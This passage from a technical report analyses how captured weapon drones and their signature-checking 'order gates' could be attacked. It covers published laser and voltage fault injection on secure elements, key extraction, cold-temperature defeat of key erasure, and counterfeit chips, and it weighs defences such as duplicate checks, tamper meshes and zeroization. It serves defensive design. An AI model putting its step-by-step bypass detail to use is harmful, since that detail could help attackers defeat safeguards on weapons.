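Ukraine has reportedly tried to make its drones harder to reuse after capture. In April 2025, Russian social media accounts described captured Ukrainian drones with software that could damage the USB port of a connected computer, block attempts to reprogram the drone, or reveal the location of anyone who flew it again. These reports come from the side that captured the drones, and there is little independent evidence of how often such software works. Even an occasional ruined computer would slow a faction converting thousands of drones by cable, but the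 software would not protect a warhead from someone who wires around the electronics.

### From capture to data, countermeasure and copy

The United States has copied an Iranian design too. In July 2025 the Pentagon displayed LUCAS, a low-cost attack drone that the Arizona company SpektreWorks derived from the Shahed-136. US officials later said the military had obtained a damaged Shahed and reverse-engineered it. Eghtesad Online's *US seeking to exploit Iran's drone achievements* (2025) reports that in December 2025 a Revolutionary Guards spokesman treated images of the American version as proof of Iran's achievements. LUCAS resembles the Shahed in shape and purpose, but its makers could fit American electronics and did not need Iran's software.

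The table measures each interval from the loss, or from the first use in Ukraine for the Shahed.

| Platform | Condition | Time to published data or findings | Time to a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RQ-170, 2011 | Nearly whole | 5 months to flight and maintenance details | 2.5 years to a display model; about 5 years to the Saeqeh |
| US glider, 2016 | Whole | None known; returned after 5 days | None known |
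| S-70, 2024 | Burned and broken | 1 month to a parts list | None known |
| Molniya with Jetson, 2026 | Wreckage; similar drones largely whole | At most 7 weeks to images and code | None known |
| Dive-LD, 2026 | Largely whole | None known; study due to begin after 2 weeks | None known |
| Shahed-136, from 2022 | Many, in all conditions | Varies | Under 3 years to LUCAS |

The times in the table end at an announcement, and the work itself may have taken much less time. The Molniya's seven weeks run from the strike to the newspaper report, but copying the contents of an unencrypted computer of this kind could take only hours. The date the United States obtained its Shahed is not public, so the time to LUCAS could be shorter or longer than the table shows.

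It is hardest to tell how long countermeasures took to develop after a capture. The Iranian engineer said Iran had developed its spoofing method partly from less advanced American drones it had captured or shot down. Iran announced two such shootdowns in January 2011 and claimed in September that it could redirect GPS-guided missiles. If he was telling the truth, the work took at least eight months and perhaps as long as four years, since Iran's drone-watching project began in 2007. Ukraine was diverting large numbers of Shaheds with false satellite signals by late 2024, about two years after the first wreckage was recovered. However, it could also have learned much of what it needed by watching the drones fly and recording radio signals.

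A reasonable planning estimate is that a captor needs days or weeks to read unprotected data, months to a few years to develop a countermeasure, and two to five years to build a copy that flies. There is no good estimate for protected data, because the only prominent claim to have read it is Iran's.

A two-hour strike order would nearly always expire before a captor could extract it, but a 30-day order on a submarine might not. The gate's design stays useful to an enemy for as long as the owner keeps it in service, which could be decades.

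### What the captures imply for an order gate

There is no public evidence that anyone defeated a cryptographic check on commands in any of these cases. No data from the glider or the S-70 has been published, and the Jetson had no encryption to break. Militants in Iraq also faced no encryption in 2009, when they used cheap software to record live video from American Predator drones. Iran may have decrypted some of the RQ-170's files, but that would not show that it could forge a signature. The Saeqeh and LUCAS show only that engineers can copy an aircraft without decrypting its files or forging a signature.

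The spoofing account is unproven, but it is more relevant to an order gate than the decryption account. According to the engineer, Iran captured the drone without breaking its control link, by giving the autopilot a false position. An order gate that relies on satellite position has the same weakness.

These captures also weaken the assumption that the enemy who recovers Drone 0417 has no second copy to practice on. That assumption held for Iran, which had only one RQ-170. But if an owner launches 10,000 cheap drones and 1% come down largely intact, the enemy has 100. He can ruin dozens while learning to bypass the gate, much as a faction in the owner's depot could.

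The owner also cannot count on an orderly shutdown, so the enemy may capture a gate in a drone whose other safeguards have already failed. The Dive-LD had broken down, and some Molniyas failed to explode. The RQ-170's software was supposed to erase its data after a malfunction, but Fox News reported that the faulty data stream may have prevented this.

The lack of a published defeat is only weak evidence that such checks hold. Iran had reasons to boast about capturing the RQ-170, but a captor who can arm an enemy's drones gains more by keeping quiet, because an owner who found out would change the design. Owners also classify their damage assessments. North Korea captured the US intelligence ship Pueblo in January 1968 with cipher machines on board, and the Soviet Union reportedly got to study them. John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, was already selling Moscow the cipher keys, and the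 Navy did not learn of his spying until 1985.

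## Physical attacks on chips that hold keys and verify signatures

Laboratories have published attacks that defeat signature checks on commercial chips. Several of the chips they have attacked protect cryptocurrency wallets or login keys, and a designer could build an order gate from the same parts.

If Drone 0417's fuze requires a reply that only the original gate can compute, and the captor can't reach the firing circuit, he has to either extract the secret used to compute it or get the original gate to accept a false order.

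### Secure elements and ordinary microcontrollers

A microcontroller is a small computer on a single chip. Manufacturers design ordinary ones to be cheap and versatile. A secure element is a microcontroller designed to protect its keys even while an attacker holds it. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) explains that manufacturers keep secure elements simple because a chip with few functions is easier to inspect.

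Secure elements have built-in defenses against physical attacks. The Infineon chip that Roche studied has two processors and encrypts its memory. The DS28C36, which Abdellatif and Hériveaux studied in *DeepCover DS28C36*, encrypts its stored keys and has an active shield, a layer of wiring that detects attempts to cut through to the circuits. Other secure elements have sensors that detect laser light.

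Many products that need protection against physical attacks don't have it. All About Industries' *Security vulnerabilities in microcontrollers detected* reports that a study for BSI, Germany's federal information security office, found that developers pay too little attention to hardware protection and often choose standard microcontrollers to save money.

Some ordinary chips now have a few of the same defenses. Raspberry Pi's RP2350 microcontroller has secure boot and detectors for electrical disturbances. The company invited researchers to attack it, then fixed several of the flaws they found. *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes an attack on the revised version by Ledger Donjon, the security laboratory of the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger. With about $250,000 of equipment, the laboratory restored debugging access that had been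 permanently disabled and read a secret from the chip's memory.

### Reading, disturbing and opening a chip

A chip's power use and radio emissions change slightly with the data it processes. In a side-channel attack, someone records these signals and infers a secret from them. The chip keeps working normally, so its owner may never notice.

Fault injection disturbs a running chip so that it computes a wrong value or skips an instruction. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, estimate that equipment for disturbing a chip's voltage or clock costs $50 to $600, equipment for electromagnetic pulses $4,000 to more than $10,000, and laser equipment $500 to more than $50,000. The success rates they collected were 1.4% for voltage and clock faults, about 2% for electromagnetic faults and nearly 100% for laser faults. These rates are only a rough guide because they come from separate experiments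 on different chips. But even a 1.4% success rate is dangerous if the attacker can keep trying, since at one attempt per second the first success would take 71 seconds on average.

A voltage fault affects the whole chip, while a laser can hit a tiny part of it. The attacker has to open the chip's package to expose the silicon to the laser, but can leave the circuits intact. In a fully invasive attack, the attacker puts needles on the internal wires or cuts and reconnects them. This can reveal data that never leaves the chip, but it takes expensive tools and usually ruins some chips.

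Attackers often combine these methods. A side channel can show when a chip makes a decision, which tells them when to inject a fault.

### How one wrong answer defeats a verifier

Verifying an order uses no secret key, so side channels mainly threaten any other secrets on the chip. Verification ends in a decision to accept or reject the order, and a fault at the right moment can make the chip accept an order it should have rejected.

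Programmers can easily overlook this danger. Roche notes that they may weaken the protections around verification to save time, because verification involves no secret. In *Fault Attacks on ECC Signature Verification*, Schneider, Auer and Wagner (2025) found a similar gap in two programs that check firmware signatures at startup. Both repeated their own checks to resist faults but called cryptographic libraries that had no such protection.

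In the Schnorr check, *g*ᶻ = *R* · *P*ᵉ, only *e* depends on the order. If a fault makes the chip skip the calculation that uses *e*, the chip tests *g*ᶻ = *R* · *P* instead, and anyone can find values of *R* and *z* that satisfy this without the private key. Schneider and colleagues produced this effect in the wolfSSL library's Ed25519 check by skipping a single function call. They simulated the faults with a debugger, so their work does not show how hard such a fault is to cause. The library's makers have since added an optional hardened version, according to their *Vulnerability Disclosure*.

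A fault can also weaken the mathematics that protects a signature. Schneider estimates in a blog post that flipping one bit of a stored curve point can cut the work of forging a signature from 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2³⁰, which an ordinary computer can manage. Two less common signature schemes are vulnerable to this, but Ed25519 is not.

Hash-based signatures have their own weak point. The signer splits a hash of the message into digits, for example from 0 to 15. To sign the digit 3, the signer takes a secret value, hashes it three times and reveals the result. Anyone can hash that result twice more to get a valid signature on the digit 5. To prevent this, the signer also signs a checksum that falls when the digits rise. For the digits 3 and 10, the checksum is (15 − 3) + (15 − 10) = 17. Raising them to 5 and 12 lowers it to 13, and a forger would have to reverse a hash to sign the lower checksum.

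A fault in the checksum removes that protection. In BSI's *Laser Fault Injection Attack on the eXtended Merkle Signature Scheme (XMSS)* (2024), researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer AISEC used a laser to cause such a fault and made a standard microcontroller accept a forged XMSS signature. Wagner, Schink and colleagues (2025) describe the same study and say the attack also applies to LMS and to SPHINCS+, the basis of SLH-DSA. An LMS key that authorizes a weapon's updates would therefore need protection against faults, even though quantum computers do not threaten it. Fraunhofer AISEC recommends calculating and checking the checksum a second time, which adds almost nothing to the total running time.

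### The attack on TROPIC01

Tropic Square, a company in Prague, makes the secure element TROPIC01 and publishes most of the chip's design. Trezor, one of Ledger's competitors, uses it in a wallet. Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* describes how two researchers got the chip to run firmware that its maker had not signed. They first succeeded on January 26, 2026, about five weeks after they started.

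The published code helped the attack by showing that the startup program compared the two sides of the Ed25519 check only once, although the chip compares them twice when it tests a signature it has just made. A laser pulse near the end of the check made the chip accept an invalid signature. The chip verifies firmware when someone installs it and again at every start, so the complete attack needs two faults and takes about an hour on average. The chip's laser detectors were switched on, but some pulses did not trigger them.

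The unauthorized firmware stays in the chip's memory, but it won't run after a restart unless the attacker injects another fault. That limits what the attack could do to a weapon in flight, since a drone can't carry the laser equipment it requires. Tropic Square's *Potential Bypass of Firmware Verification by Laser Fault Injection* (2026) confirms that the firmware could also read user data and private keys, which is a more lasting danger. If one of those keys were used to produce the reply that Drone 0417's fuze expects, an attacker could permanently defeat the link between gate and fuze with an hour of laboratory work.

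A separate store, which limits how often anyone can guess a PIN, withstood a month of further attempts. Ledger Donjon concluded that the store's protection was in the hardware and that firmware could not bypass it. Tropic Square then examined the design and found an attack that worked. Ledger Donjon broke the store too, after being told only that an attack existed. Both attacks require unauthorized firmware, so they depend on the original laser fault.

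Tropic Square's *TROPIC01 Security Advisory* (2026) rates the severity as medium, 5.7 out of 10. It says an attacker would need the device, expert knowledge and more than €30,000 of laboratory equipment, and that the company has no evidence of real attacks. Tropic Square plans to publish details of the storage flaw in spring 2027.

Tropic Square cannot completely fix chips already sold because the faulty check is in a startup program stored in permanent memory. The company advised customers to disable the mode that accepts updates. Ledger Donjon used one more fault to get the chip back into that mode, with a success rate near 90%, and still completed the attack in under an hour. Tropic Square scheduled a redesigned chip for late 2026. Fixing a similar flaw in an order gate would require replacing the gate in every weapon.

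### A certified card and a leaking key

Tangem's wallet is a plastic card with a Samsung secure element certified to EAL6+, a high level of the Common Criteria security standard. In Ledger Donjon's *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack*, a researcher used a laser to make the card skip one check and accept a new password without the old one. The laboratory cost about $250,000, and learning how the chip behaved took much longer than the attack. After that, each card took about two hours, and every attempt to repeat the result succeeded. Tangem cannot patch the cards because their firmware cannot be updated.

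Tangem called the risk to everyday users "virtually non-existent", according to *Ledger researchers disclose Tangem card flaw* (The Block, 2026). Writing for Tangem in *Our Response to Ledger Donjon's Latest Report*, Nilov says the report omits key details and could mislead readers. Ledger is a competitor with an interest in such findings, and its own wallets have also been compromised. Zetter (2026) reports in *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?* that thieves took about $102 million after someone added circuits to them. Tangem's defense is also weaker for a weapon, because someone who loses a card may be able to move the money with a backup card before a thief can open the chip, but an army cannot remotely remove the explosive from a captured warhead.

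Roche demonstrated EUCLEAK, an attack that extracts a private key, on the YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to websites. The device signs with its private key and a one-time random number *k*, as in a Schnorr signature. The duration of one calculation on *k* varied slightly with the value of *k*, and Roche could measure this from the chip's radio emission. In the Schnorr equation, *z* = *k* + *e*·*s*, anyone who learns *k* can solve for the private key *s*. The YubiKey's scheme, ECDSA, uses a different equation with the same weakness.

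Finding and exploiting the flaw took two years. Repeating the attack takes only a few minutes with the device, about €10,000 of equipment and a day of computing. Roche thinks better software could cut the computing time to less than an hour. Infineon has written a fix.

On Drone 0417, a leak like this could reveal the drone's identity key or the secret it shares with the fuze. The officials' signing devices hold key shares, so a few minutes of access to one could matter more to an attacker than months of access to a captured drone.

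Dashes in the table mark gaps in the published summaries.

| Target | Certification | Result | Equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TROPIC01 | — | Ran unsigned firmware; secret store broken later | Over €30,000 | 5 weeks to first success, then about 1 hour |
| Tangem card | EAL6+ for the Samsung chip | Accepted a new password | About $250,000 | Long preparation, then about 2 hours per card |
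| Microcontroller running XMSS | — | Accepted a forged signature | Laser bench | — |
| YubiKey 5 | EAL6+ for the Infineon chip | Private key extracted | About €10,000 | 2 years of research, then minutes of access and a day of computing |
| DS28C36 | — | Protected memory read | Laser bench | Weeks of failed attempts, then within a day |

### What a Common Criteria certificate promises

Under Common Criteria, an accredited laboratory tests a product against a written list of security claims, and a government body issues the certificate. The evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, describes how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, and a plus sign means the product also met some requirements beyond that level. A separate scale, AVA_VAN, rates from 1 to 5 how capable an attacker the testers had to imitate.

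Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes a demanding test of an open-source security chip. The institute attacked the chip with lasers and side-channel measurements, and used the faint light from working transistors to find the relevant circuits.

A high certificate is good evidence that skilled people looked for practical attacks on a particular version of a product and found none, but it doesn't prove that none exist. The EUCLEAK flaw went undetected through about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN levels 4 and 5 over 14 years. Roche needed two years to turn a visible timing difference into an attack, which is probably more effort than a laboratory can spend on one part of one product.

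The Tangem attack exposed a different gap, because the check that failed was in Tangem's own firmware and Samsung's certificate covers the chip. The chip did resist, and several cards stopped working after about 256 disturbances, apparently because the chip was counting them. An owner who buys certified chips for an order gate therefore needs to have the gate's own program evaluated on them. The security claims must also cover resistance to false acceptance, since a chip could keep every key secret and still approve a forged order.

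### When two checks are better than one

The simplest defense is to check twice. Suppose a fault defeats one check in 1 attempt out of 1,000, and the attacker can make ten attempts per second. He gets past a single check in 100 seconds on average. If he must defeat two independent checks in the same attempt, his chance is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,

and the average time rises to 28 hours. A limit on detected faults makes the second check more valuable still. If the chip detects every attempt and shuts down permanently after 256, the attacker has a 23% chance of defeating a single check first, but only about a 0.03% chance of defeating both.

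This calculation assumes that the attacker never improves. Abdellatif and Hériveaux spent several weeks trying single laser faults on the DS28C36 without reading its protected memory. They then compared 200,000 recordings of its power use and found two moments when the chip seemed to check whether the memory was locked. By firing a pulse at each of those moments, both at the same spot, they could read the memory 99% of the time. The second check had added weeks to their work, but it gave almost no protection once they knew where and when to aim.

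Checks that run on the same circuit are rarely independent, because a laser position that defeats one will often defeat the other. If both checks read the same stored result, a fault in that result defeats both. An attacker may also be able to tell whether the first check has passed. He can then perfect one fault before starting on the other, which in the example takes around 2,000 attempts instead of a million. The extra step that Tropic Square's advice imposed on attackers also added little protection, since its 90% success rate multiplied the expected number of attempts by only 1.1.

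Ledger Donjon recommends putting checks at several points in a program and representing "yes" and "no" by long patterns that differ in many bits, so that flipping one bit produces neither. The long patterns protect the stored answer, but not necessarily the decision that produces it. TROPIC01 already used a long pattern for "valid", but the laser still made the chip report a valid signature.

Random delays make a fault harder to time. If the signature check can happen at any of 1,000 moments, a blindly timed pulse is 1,000 times less likely to hit it. But the delay helps little if the attacker can see when the check begins. TROPIC01 verifies signatures on a separate processor that draws less power than the main one, so the check was easy to spot in recordings of the chip's power use. Delays also help less against the XMSS attack, which Fraunhofer AISEC says had an unusually long window for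 the fault.

Sensors can also miss attacks, as TROPIC01's did with some laser pulses. On the Tangem card, Ledger Donjon found a way to keep the chip from recording most of the disturbances it detected. Cards that had lasted a few minutes under attack then lasted more than a day. A weapon's designer also has to consider false alarms, because a sensor that mistakes a hard launch or a nearby radar for an attack could shut down a working gate and leave the weapon unusable.

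### Two different chips

Two chips from different makers come closer to independence if each verifies the order and controls its own switch in the firing path. Learning one chip's layout doesn't help an attacker with the other. The two should also run different cryptographic libraries, because a single flaw in a shared library could defeat both.

Wallet makers have tried a related design that splits a secret between chips. An earlier version of the Coldcard wallet kept an encrypted secret in one chip and the decryption key in another. Hériveaux (2021) broke both chips in *Defeating a secure element with multiple laser fault injections*. A later version divided the protection among three chips. Ledger's researchers have attacked each of them, but Abdellatif and Hériveaux think it would be hard to defeat all three in one device.

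In these wallets, an attacker can work on one chip at a time. If one takes an hour and the other takes two, the second chip adds two hours rather than multiplying the difficulty. An order gate can be harder to attack because its two approvals can expire. If the switches stay closed for only a hundredth of a second, the attacker has to fault both chips almost simultaneously, which probably requires two laser benches. Even so, a prepared attacker who defeats each chip 90% of the time would defeat both 81% of the time. The second chip also causes more wrong refusals, as a second gate on a missile does.

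A faction that holds thousands of drones may be limited more by equipment than by these odds. At two hours per chip and ten hours a day, one $250,000 bench can process five drones a day, so 500 drones would take 100 days. Ten benches would cut that to ten days but cost $2.5 million, and few depots have staff who can run them. If the gate used an ordinary microcontroller that is vulnerable to voltage faults, the faction could equip all 40 of its technicians for $24,000.

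### Automated searches for faults

Much of the effort in these studies went into finding a fault that works, and software is making that search faster. *GlitchLab* (Hossain, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the test-equipment company Keysight that injects voltage faults and uses the chip's response to choose its next attempt. It learns from successes and also from crashes and garbled replies, which older methods often treat as plain failures.

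The team tested two versions of the system on three copies of the same circuit board. On encryption and program-flow targets, the two versions needed 2 to 85 times fewer attempts than established search methods and 26 to 1,237 times less time. On a password check, which resembles an order gate's final yes-or-no decision, the established methods found nothing in 5,000 attempts, while both versions succeeded.

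The board was not a secure element. Someone must still connect the equipment and give the system a range of settings to search. Hossain and colleagues expect the approach to extend to electromagnetic faults, but they have not tested it with lasers or on a chip that shuts down after too many disturbances. If it works there too, it will shorten the weeks of preparation before it shortens the hours spent on each chip. That would help an enemy with one captured drone more than a faction with 10,000, whose effort would go mainly into repeating the attack on every gate.

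## Detecting tampering and erasing keys

An attacker has to open Drone 0417 and reach the gate's chip before he can aim a laser at the chip. Sensors around the gate can detect this and trigger a tamper response, an automatic action such as disabling a part or erasing keys. Erasing keys so that nobody can recover them is called zeroization.

### Sensing an intrusion

Many high-security modules have a mesh of fine conducting tracks around the electronics. Drilling through a track changes the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which a circuit measures and compares with a stored value. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the circuit triggers the response. A light sensor inside a dark case detects when someone opens the case, while temperature and voltage sensors detect attempts to push the chip outside its normal range. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a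 study of protections for AI chips, suggests letting each of many sensors trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot prevent it by defeating one sensor.

A mesh cannot be resealed once opened, which makes it awkward for a drone that needs servicing. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) tested an alternative that monitors the whole inside of a metal case. Two antennas measure how radio waves travel inside the case, and any object that enters changes the pattern. Over ten days, a robot inserted a 1-millimeter-thick needle into a running server through 117 different holes, to a depth of 40 millimeters. With the alarm threshold set so that no normal measurement exceeded it, a laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 holes (97% to 99%). Radio chips costing less than $5 detected it at 90 to 108 holes (77% to 92%).

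These results somewhat overstate how well the method detects tampering, because the team tested only the part of the server that the antennas covered well. A drone also vibrates more than a server. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) proposes adjustable reflectors inside the case to make the system less sensitive to moving parts such as fans.

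Motion can also reveal tampering. Staat and colleagues mention a design that spins the protected module at more than 500 revolutions per minute, so an attacker has to stop it to reach the electronics. A stored weapon can't keep a motor running for years, and a simple motion sensor would have to avoid raising an alarm when the weapon is trucked, moved by forklift or launched.

### Enclosures that generate the key

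In *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022) studied covers and envelopes that protect a key without a battery. The envelope is 0.3 millimeters thick and has two layers of 16 copper electrodes each. Tiny manufacturing variations give every envelope a different pattern of capacitances, and the electronics inside measure this pattern at startup to compute a key that decrypts the stored secrets. A 0.3-millimeter drill hole destroys two electrodes, which changes the pattern and should change the key.

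Temperature also changes the pattern. Warming a cover from 20°C to 60°C moved some readings by more than ten times the typical measurement noise. The electronics therefore need error correction that removes the changes caused by temperature but not those caused by drilling. In simulations of the team's method, an attacker who had drilled through the enclosure still had to guess about 100 bits of the key, which leaves far too many combinations to try.

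Sensors have the same problem. Garb and colleagues cite a commercial security module that treats any temperature below −20°C as tampering. In a standard atmosphere, the air at 6,000 meters is −24°C, so an unheated drone with that limit could erase its keys during an ordinary flight.

According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), these enclosures protect secrets even while the power is off. But *Technical Options* warns that generating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running device, so the designer may also need active sensors. A Sandia National Laboratories report, *Arms Control Opportunities for Inherently Safe and Secure Nuclear Command* (2019), explores using manufacturing variations to generate keys inside a nuclear weapon when needed, instead of storing them in memory.

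### What FIPS 140-3 requires

FIPS 140-3 is the US standard for cryptographic modules that federal agencies use. The table combines summaries from the chipmaker AMD (*Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC*, 2024) and the testing company atsec (2019).

| Level | Enclosure and tamper evidence | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | None |
| 2 | Opaque covering that shows signs of tampering | None |
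| 3 | Strong enclosure or hard coating that resists probing | Immediate zeroization when someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | As level 3 | Zeroization after a breach anywhere in the enclosure |

All four levels require some means of zeroization, even where nothing triggers it automatically. At level 3, the maker can either build in protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages or show by testing that they do not compromise the module. Level 4 requires that protection to be built in, and it also requires defenses against fault injection.

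*Technical Options* counted four devices on sale with a level 4 rating for physical security. It found no public report of a break in any of them, but judged that a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures. The rating also falls short for an order gate because the standard protects secrets, so a level 4 module could erase all its keys and still leave the warhead next to it in working order.

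### Erasing a key in the cold

Designers can make a key easy to erase by storing it in memory that needs constant power, which a small battery provides when the main supply is off. When a sensor detects an intrusion, a circuit overwrites the key or disconnects the battery.

Overwriting a key is safer than just cutting power to the memory, because memory cells can hold their contents for a while without power, and for longer in the cold, an effect called remanence. A key that sits in the same cells for years can also age the transistors slightly and leave an imprint that survives erasure. The gate can reduce this by regularly swapping the stored ones and zeros.

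Cold can also stop the erasure from starting. In *Chypothermia*, Khojasteh Dana, Butler and colleagues (2026) attacked a version of the OpenTitan security chip that they had built on a programmable chip. At room temperature, its sensor detected an electrical attack and erased the key. At −36°C, the sensor reacted too slowly to the same attack and the key survived. The temperature alarm did not go off because it was set to −40°C.

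A higher alarm threshold would cause false alarms in the Arctic. The team says military drones usually don't treat temperature as a sign of tampering, because a false alarm could end a mission. Its remedy is to surround the sensor with small heating circuits, which restored key erasure but raised the chip's power use from 30 to 323 milliwatts while they were on. The extra power would drain a typical coin cell in two or three hours, so this defense suits a drone in flight better than one in storage.

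### Ten years without power

A sensor and its memory might draw 10 microamps. A lithium battery rated at 1 amp-hour could in theory supply that for 11 years, though aging and cold would shorten its life. At 1 milliamp, the same battery would last six weeks. A simple mesh might therefore be practical for a munition stored in a depot for a decade, but a sensor that draws much more power would not.

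Staat and colleagues say that a loss of power, even a temporary one, must count as tampering, because someone could have altered the sensors while they were off. If the secret exists only in battery-backed memory, a dead battery erases it. An enemy who captures the weapon then can't recover the secret, but the owner can't use the weapon until someone reloads it. If the secret is in permanent memory, the weapon still works after the battery dies, but a captor can open it while the sensors are off.

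A key-generating enclosure avoids this choice if ten years of aging do not change the key. Materials that permanently change shape when someone tampers with them also need no power, according to *Nanoelectromechanical Systems (NEMS) for Hardware Security in Advanced Packaging* (2026). They can show an inspector that someone opened the weapon but can't prevent its use.

The owner could also store the weapon without a secret and load one before each mission, as in the Weinstein patent. The tamper sensors would then need power for days instead of years. But the officials would have to approve each release of the secret. Otherwise, a faction at the depot could load it without their approval.

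### When there is no secret to erase

An order gate may hold only a public verification key. Erasing that key would keep the gate locked, but a captor who wires around the gate doesn't need the key. A useful tamper response has to disable a part or erase a secret that the weapon needs.

The secret could be the one the gate uses to answer the fuze, or a key that decrypts the corrections for this drone's sensors. If the officials keep the decryption key until they approve a strike, the drone has nothing to erase before then. *Technical Options* points out that when many devices share the same encrypted firmware, an attacker needs only one readable copy to unlock all his devices, and a single employee could leak it. Encrypting data specific to one drone avoids this weakness.

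Disabling a part follows the example of the protective skins on nuclear weapons. The part must be something other than the gate, such as the firing circuit or the flight computer. *Technical Options* describes three methods of disabling AI chips. Capacitors can destroy circuits with a surge of voltage, and designers could add them to existing products. Antifuses are tiny links that a voltage pulse closes permanently, but they must be part of the chip's original design. Nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, could destroy a chip's surface, but it is more experimental.

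| | Erasing a secret | Disabling a part |
|---|---|---|
| Battery dead at capture | Secret already gone, if only the battery preserved it | Part still works |
| What the captor needs | The missing data, or a fuze that doesn't require the secret | A spare part, perhaps from another captured drone |
| After a false alarm | A technician reloads the secret | A technician replaces the part |

For most drones, erasing a secret is the better choice because it still works when the power fails and costs less to reverse. Disabling a part makes more sense if the part is custom-made and the owner keeps few spares. Neither method affects the explosive.

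### Self-destruction

DARPA's Vanishing Programmable Resources program, which began in 2013, funded electronics that break up on command. In 2015, the Xerox research center PARC demonstrated a chip on stressed glass that shattered when a small heater cracked it. Shattering the gate's chip would destroy its secrets, but a captor could still wire around the fragments.

Destroying the whole drone leaves much less to capture. Israel's Harpy, which dives on radar transmitters, reportedly destroys itself if it finds no target. But the fault that brings a drone down may also disable its self-destruct system, leaving a live charge for a farmer or a bomb disposal team to find.

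A charge that explodes when someone opens the case is even more dangerous, because that person may be one of the owner's technicians. It would also conflict with the fuze safety rules, because detonating a stored weapon's warhead would require a way to bypass the features that sense a launch. Even a response that only burns the electronics needs a safe distance or a barrier between the heat and the explosive.

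### False alarms across 10,000 weapons

Suppose the owner has 10,000 weapons in service for ten years, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of a false alarm. The expected number of false alarms is

10,000 × 10 × 0.001 = 100.

The cost depends on what the response does. The prices here are made up.

| Response | Cost of one false alarm | Cost of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Erase a secret | $500 | $50,000 |
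| Burn out a circuit | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Destroy the weapon | $100,000 | $10 million, plus any deaths and injuries |

If each of 100,000 weapons had ten sensors, any one of which could trigger the tamper response, and each sensor had a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the owner should expect about 1,000 false alarms. Requiring two sensors to agree would eliminate most of them, but if a weapon had only two sensors, an attacker could prevent the response by defeating either one.

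By the same arithmetic as for wrong refusals, showing that a sensor meets the 0.1% target takes about 2,300 weapon-years without a false alarm, such as 230 weapons for ten years. The radio experiment ran for ten days on one server. Even if the team had fixed its threshold in advance, its lack of false alarms would have ruled out only rates above roughly one every three or four days.

Like wrong refusals, false alarms can occur in many weapons at once. If a depot's heating failed in January, the cold could cause 2,000 weapons to erase their secrets in one night.

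If someone also tampers with five weapons during the ten years and the sensors detect all five, only 5 of the 105 alarms are genuine. Technicians who have reloaded dozens of weapons after false alarms may stop looking for intruders, and an insider could pass off his own tampering as one more fault. The owner should therefore require an inspection, and approval from outside the depot, before anyone reloads a secret.

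### The EP-3 landing on Hainan

On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3E surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The damaged plane landed at a Chinese air base on Hainan Island with 24 people on board. According to The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017), the crew had about 40 minutes between the collision and the landing, though a crew member said only about 20 remained after the pilot decided to land.

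The crew erased the memory of the plane's cipher devices and threw most of the key material out of a hatch, but sixteen cryptographic keys stayed on board. The fire ax was too blunt to be much use, so they stamped on laptops and bent them over a chair, which did not reliably destroy the data. Only one crew member had ever taken part in an in-flight destruction drill.

The U.S. Navy and NSA's *EP-3 Damage Assessment* concluded that the crew had enough time to throw out everything sensitive, and named poor training as the main cause of the losses. Similarly, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment* found that most of the material aboard the Pueblo in 1968 was compromised despite the crew's attempts to destroy it.

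The damage on Hainan depended largely on what the designers had assumed. The designers of the cipher devices expected some to be lost eventually, so they made security depend on keys that usually changed every day. Within 15 hours the United States had replaced every exposed key except one for satellite navigation, which had 250,000 users and took nearly two weeks to replace. The investigators rated the cryptographic damage as low. The designers of the eavesdropping equipment had relied on the crew to protect or destroy it, and the investigators rated the damage to tactical capabilities as medium.

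Using a public verification key takes the cipher designers' approach further, because a captured key doesn't need to be replaced. The drone's other secrets have to be erased by automatic rules, since there is no crew to judge when capture is likely. The drone could erase them when a sensor detects an intrusion, when it lands outside an approved area, or when a mission timer runs out without a signed extension. The timer is the hardest of these for a captor to defeat if the secrets are in battery-backed memory, because cutting the power also erases them. But the captor can work on the drone until the timer expires, and the timer can disarm a drone whose mission runs long.

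An enemy can also trigger the response deliberately. Staat and colleagues note that jamming their radio sensor does this, and they conclude that an attacker gains no advantage from it. That is true when the attacker wants to steal secrets from a server, but an enemy facing a weapon may want only to trigger the response. He could also do so by faking a satellite position that makes a drone appear to have landed in the wrong place. The position rule should therefore apply only when other sensors, such as an airspeed sensor, confirm that the drone is on the ground.

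## Counterfeit chips and hidden circuits

Tamper sensors protect a gate only after the owner has installed it, and by then the gate may already be compromised. Suppose the maker of Drone 0417 runs short of chips and buys some from a dealer. Scrap dealers can pull used chips off discarded circuit boards, clean them and relabel them. A recycled chip may verify signatures correctly on a test bench but fail in the cold at 6,000 meters, causing the drone to refuse a valid order.

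The dealer might instead sell clones, which are copies made by an unauthorized factory. A clone of a secure element could run the gate's program correctly but lack the original's shield and sensors. It would pass the same tests, yet an attacker might defeat it with voltage-fault equipment costing a few hundred dollars instead of a $250,000 laser bench.

A saboteur could also add a hidden circuit that accepts a secret input in place of a signature, or load their own verification key at the factory.

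### Fake parts in US military equipment

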